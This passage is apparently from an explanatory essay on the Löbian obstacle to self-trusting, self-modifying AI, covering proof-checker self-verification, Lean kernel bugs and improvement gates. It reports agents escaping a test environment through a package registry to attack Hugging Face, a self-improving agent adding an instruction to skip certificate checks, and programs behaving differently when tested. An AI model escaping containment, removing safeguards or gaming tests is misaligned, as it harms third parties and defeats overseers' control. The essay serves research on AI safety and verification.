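| Highest EU(π(o) = a, π(ō) = shut) for any a | 6 | At least as high, because waiting is one of the options for a |
| Highest EU(π(o) = a, π(ō) = b) for any a and b | 10 | At least as high, because "shut" is one of the options for b |
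| Highest EU(π(o) = a, π(ō) = b\*) for any a | 10 | At least as high, by faith in joint argmax |
| Highest EU(π(o) = a, π(ō) = b†) for any a | 10 | Equal, by action coordination |
| Highest EU(π(o) = a) for any a | 10 | Equal, by knowledge of decision procedure |

In every line, a ranges only over actions that modify nothing. The values never decrease from one line to the next, so m is worth no more than the best ordinary action, which is to release water and leave Tuesday's decision until Tuesday. The same steps apply to every other modification. Limited self-modification ensures that two observations are enough for the argument.

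Action coordination holds here because opening is better on Tuesday whatever happens on Monday. It fails for the two buttons, where red looks better on its own but the best pair is green and green.

### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

The program never had to predict that it would open the gates on Tuesday, so Demski and colleagues think the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. Their main criticism is that faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know the value of its later choice, or else overestimate it, even though it need not know what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

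In the example, uncertainty about b\* can lead the program to rewire Tuesday's response. Suppose the program can evaluate any particular pair of actions but has not yet compared them all, just as Deep Blue's makers could not have put an exact value on its next move. The program assigns an 80% probability to b\* being "open" and 20% to it being "shut". Releasing water and leaving Tuesday alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Releasing water and rewiring Tuesday's response to "open" is worth 10, so the program rewires it.

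The proof uses this assumption only once, so an error in it does not grow along the chain. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most 0.8, a modification can look better by at most 0.8. This limit is reassuring when rewiring carries a penalty, but the agent could still slightly prefer to remove a safeguard.

The assumption of limited self-modification is just as restrictive for the reservoir. The theorem covers changes to one response, but a replacement with a better suggester might respond differently to a vast number of readings. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this assumption considerably, but not entirely. An agent that learns from experience cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

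The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's framework could make sense of these, but no program can compute it. Logical induction is computable, but it fits updateless decisions badly. An updateless agent is supposed to act as it would have wished at the start, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. A sentence describing its complete state of belief is also far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far, so it cannot judge the likelihood of the states it might be in. Demski and Martín Soto developed a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues consider it not very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

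### A contented parent and a safe successor

A parent that reasons in PA+1 and approves a successor that reasons in PA has proved that the successor's actions achieve the goal, which is true if PA+1 is sound. The theorem about updateless agents instead concerns what the parent prefers, and every number in the chain comes from the parent's own probabilities and utilities.

A parent can therefore trust a successor for bad reasons. If no modifications are available, it trusts every successor by definition. Overconfidence also makes trust easier, since faith in joint argmax allows the parent to overestimate the value of its successor's choice. If the program valued Tuesday's unknown choice at 15 instead of 10, it would be even less inclined to interfere.

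The parent's values may also be wrong. Suppose the engineers forgot to tell the program about a village below the dam, which would flood if the program both released water on Monday and opened the gates on Tuesday. The true value of that pair might be −1000, but the program's table lists it as 10. All five assumptions can still hold, because they concern only the program's own expectations. The program therefore leaves Tuesday's response unchanged, and the gates open.

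## Does the obstacle affect AI systems being built now?

People who build proof checkers already face the obstacle. A bug in a checker could let a false theorem through, so it makes sense to verify the checker itself. But the checker's own theory is not strong enough for that, so its builders have to choose another one.

### Checkers that verify checkers

In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used the proof checker HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own core, which is about 400 lines of code. HOL Light works in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL contains arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison proved two nearby results instead:

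HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

HOL with an extra axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, we can suppose that there is only one. Every collection HOL can then build from that object and the two truth values is finite, so they all fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL provides. With the axiom, the containing set must also have room for the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of *that* set, and so on. HOL cannot prove that such a large set exists, but axiom I states that one does. The first result is like a parent approving a successor with a weaker theory, and the second is like T+1 proving that T is consistent.

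The first result is more useful than it looks, because almost all the known implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables, and they would cause a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might take a truth value called x and always return a different variable, of another type, that is also called x. If a later step gives both variables the same type, a checker that fails to rename one of them will treat them as the same variable, and the function will return its own input. Harrison proved that the modelled core handles such cases correctly, though the proof does not cover definitions. A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it wrongly accept this proof, but Harrison thought this unlikely and pointed out that a different checker could check the proof again.

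Bugs are still the main practical worry. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel of the proof checker Lean, the part that every proof must pass, accepted it. The fault was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. The disproof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug.

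Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, had already verified the main body of a Lean checker, but not the part that handles these definitions. During that work, Carneiro found another bug by trying and failing to prove that the code was correct. The kernel tracked an expression's variables with a number stored in 20 bits, which reset to 0 if it grew too large. The kernel then treated the expression as if it had no variables, which was enough to derive a contradiction.

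Since October 2026, Lean has come with a checker called con-leche, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The AI model Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, note that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent together with the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

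The obstacle requires people who build checkers to make one extra assumption, and only once. A system that replaces its own checker may need to make such an assumption repeatedly.

### An operating system that replaces itself

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) discusses an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. In the simpler design, the system installs a version that comes with a proof of safety and leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. The engineers have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

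They can do the second part with a result that Fallenstein and Kumar implemented in HOL4, another checker for HOL. If a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, we can build a model of HOL inside HOL in which a sentence A means the same as it does outside. Whatever HOL proves is true in this model, so if HOL proves A, then A holds. But the proof of A may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, not the assumption about the cardinal.

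This restriction matters in a more general design, where a new version may also change the replacement mechanism. Each version must then be able to repeat the argument for the next one. Fallenstein and Kumar adapt the method of trusting a successor for κ more steps. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs v if it has a proof in HOL that

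for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

By their theorem, the existence of such a proof implies that

for every t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

So trusting the proof requires one more cardinal. But if every version that the current system v₀ might install is safe for t updates, v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. This gives C(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀), which has the same form as the requirement for v. The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel out, and the next version can use the same argument. The engineers still have to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system of this kind for future work.

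Milawa is a proof checker that already lets users replace the whole checker. The user must prove that, for any statement A, if the new version proves A, the old version can prove it too. This does not require proving that A is true, so Löb's theorem does not get in the way. The new version may find proofs faster, but it cannot prove anything the old version could not.

### Proving a property of one program

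Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from proving that a particular program is safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines a safe program as one that causes no violation on any input, however many steps it runs. Turing showed that no single method can determine whether each program is safe, but this does not rule out a proof for a particular safe program.

The usual proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. Suppose a routine must keep a gate's position between 0 and 10. The gate starts at 0, and the routine moves it up by 1 only if its position is below 10 and down by 1 only if its position is above 0. No step can take the gate out of range, so by induction it stays in range however long the routine runs. The proof is about positions and steps, and it doesn't need to assume that whatever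 is provable is true.

Kang and Kim note that verified software, such as the operating system kernel seL4, relies on proofs of this kind. AI systems now help with the work. Lean also comes with con-ron, a version of con-leche in the programming language Rust. De Moura reports that Breitner used AI to translate con-leche and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Different software compiles and runs the two versions, so a bug in one version's software is unlikely to affect the other.

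Proofs like these solve a different problem from the one that stopped the reservoir program. The program could use such methods to prove that its replacement's checker accepts only valid proofs in T. It would still need to establish that what T proves about the gates is true, and it can't do that by inspecting the replacement's code.

The program can sometimes avoid this question. Suppose a separate routine limits how far the gates can open in an hour. If the program can prove that this limit will always hold, whatever its replacement concludes, it doesn't need to trust the replacement's reasoning to rely on the limit. But a limit that prevents every flood might also prevent the replacement from releasing water in an emergency.

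The limit also has to cover every route to the gates. Kang and Kim discuss the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents escaped through a package registry, a service for downloading software. The environment's designers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof that the environment was safe *as designed* would not have prevented the escape.

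Kang and Kim also point out that any such proof depends on the consistency of T, which T cannot prove. They still see an advantage because engineers can rely on a single claim about T, which logicians have studied for a century, instead of a new, unproved claim about each program.

### Rewriting on proof or on tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that a program able to simulate and modify its own code is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and so has the same guarantee of optimality. But such a program would also be unable, like the Gödel machine, to prove any action strictly better than its default. Alexander's machine shows that access to one's own code does not remove the obstacle.

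The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps the idea of self-rewriting but drops the requirement for proofs. It is an AI agent that rewrites the code around its language model and keeps an archive of its variants. As Zhang and colleagues stress, it depends on external benchmarks to decide which changes are improvements. The Löbian obstacle does not stop a system like this, because the system can change its code without a proof.

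A test can show what a program does on one input, and many tests can provide good statistical evidence of how it behaves on others. If a reservoir program made a dangerous choice on 1% of readings, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests on randomly chosen readings. But if it made one on only one reading in a million, it would almost certainly pass all 300. The evidence is also weaker if future readings differ from those tested, or if the program can detect a test and behave differently.

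Tests can even introduce a fault that later generations inherit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters added benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates. In response, the improving agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

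Pu and colleagues warn that when a system changes how it improves itself, earlier verification may no longer apply. Fallenstein and Kumar's general operating system faces the same problem. The Hyperagents experiment supports the warning but is not an example of the Löbian obstacle, because its agents never tried to prove their successors safe.

### Improvements that a gate has to miss

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and reject everything else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the present program outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a program that is no better or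 reject an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

This limit is different from Löb's. Suppose the gate accepts the candidate only if it finds a proof in PA, with at most a million symbols, that the candidate outputs 1. If PA is consistent, the gate finds no such proof and rejects the candidate, which then outputs 1. PA can prove that the candidate outputs 1 by working through the gate's entire search, but that proof must be longer than a million symbols. The gate has missed an improvement without approving anything bad. An agent might accept this, since it doesn't need to find every good successor, but the Löbian obstacle would still prevent it from approving a successor that reasons as it does.

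Kang and Kim prove that any program that searches for proofs, if limited in how many candidates it may try, will fail on infinitely many provable sentences, however well it chooses the candidates. A better suggester finds more proofs within the limit, but a failed search is still not evidence that no proof exists.

A gate that uses a test of limited length can reliably check a finite list of candidates, but only for how well they do on that test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. At the reservoir, this could happen if each replacement did better in a month-long trial in ways that put more strain on the dam in later years.

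### Is a fixed checker enough?

Some researchers think AI systems can improve a great deal without solving the obstacle. A system chooses its own changes, so it can keep to those that are easy to verify. The reservoir program could replace a slow method of sorting its readings with a faster one after proving that both always give the same order. Its suggester could also become much better while people keep its checker fixed.

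Researchers who work on the obstacle reply that detailed proofs about code will not be enough for a long line of successors. Today's program cannot inspect its millionth successor, which a far more capable program will have designed using principles that nobody knows yet. Today's program therefore has to argue in general terms that safe systems build only safe systems, the kind of argument that Löb's theorem restricts. This reply is convincing only if we want a system to redesign itself that far without outside approval and with proof at every step.

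In a 2024 exchange, Demski questioned the demand for proof and reported having lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic results might be strong enough and rely on less suspicious solutions. It also seemed better to Demski to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and that its successors keep them than to prove every action safe. Demski still expected reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

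Demski still thought self-trust mattered, because an AI system that cannot justifiably trust itself may have a motive to change itself, and the change could remove a safety guarantee. The other participant in the exchange preferred to fix the top level of the learning algorithm and let the rest become very capable. Demski answered that if nobody understands a system's learned algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

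Lean's recent history shows how hard it is to keep even a small checker unchanged. Kang and Kim list several soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in 2026, including three found by AI systems. A system that could never change its checker would have kept those bugs. Milawa's rule would allow such a repair, because the new checker proves nothing that the old one couldn't. But a checker with a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof can prove anything, including that a dangerous replacement satisfies the rule. Someone outside the system therefore still has to find the bug. The rule would also reject a sound checker with a new axiom that lets it prove more. To accept that checker, the system would need a reason to believe the axiom.
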